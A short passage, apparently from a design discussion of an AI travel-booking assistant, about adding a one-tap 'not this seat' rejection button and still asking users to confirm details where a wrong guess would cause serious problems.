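Letting people reject a guess without supplying a replacement may help too, since people checking emissions figures rejected fewer of them when they also had to type in the right value. A "not this seat" button would take one tap, and the assistant could then offer alternatives. But a traveller who never opens the confirmation email won't see the button, so the assistant still has to ask about details where a wrong guess would cause serious problems.
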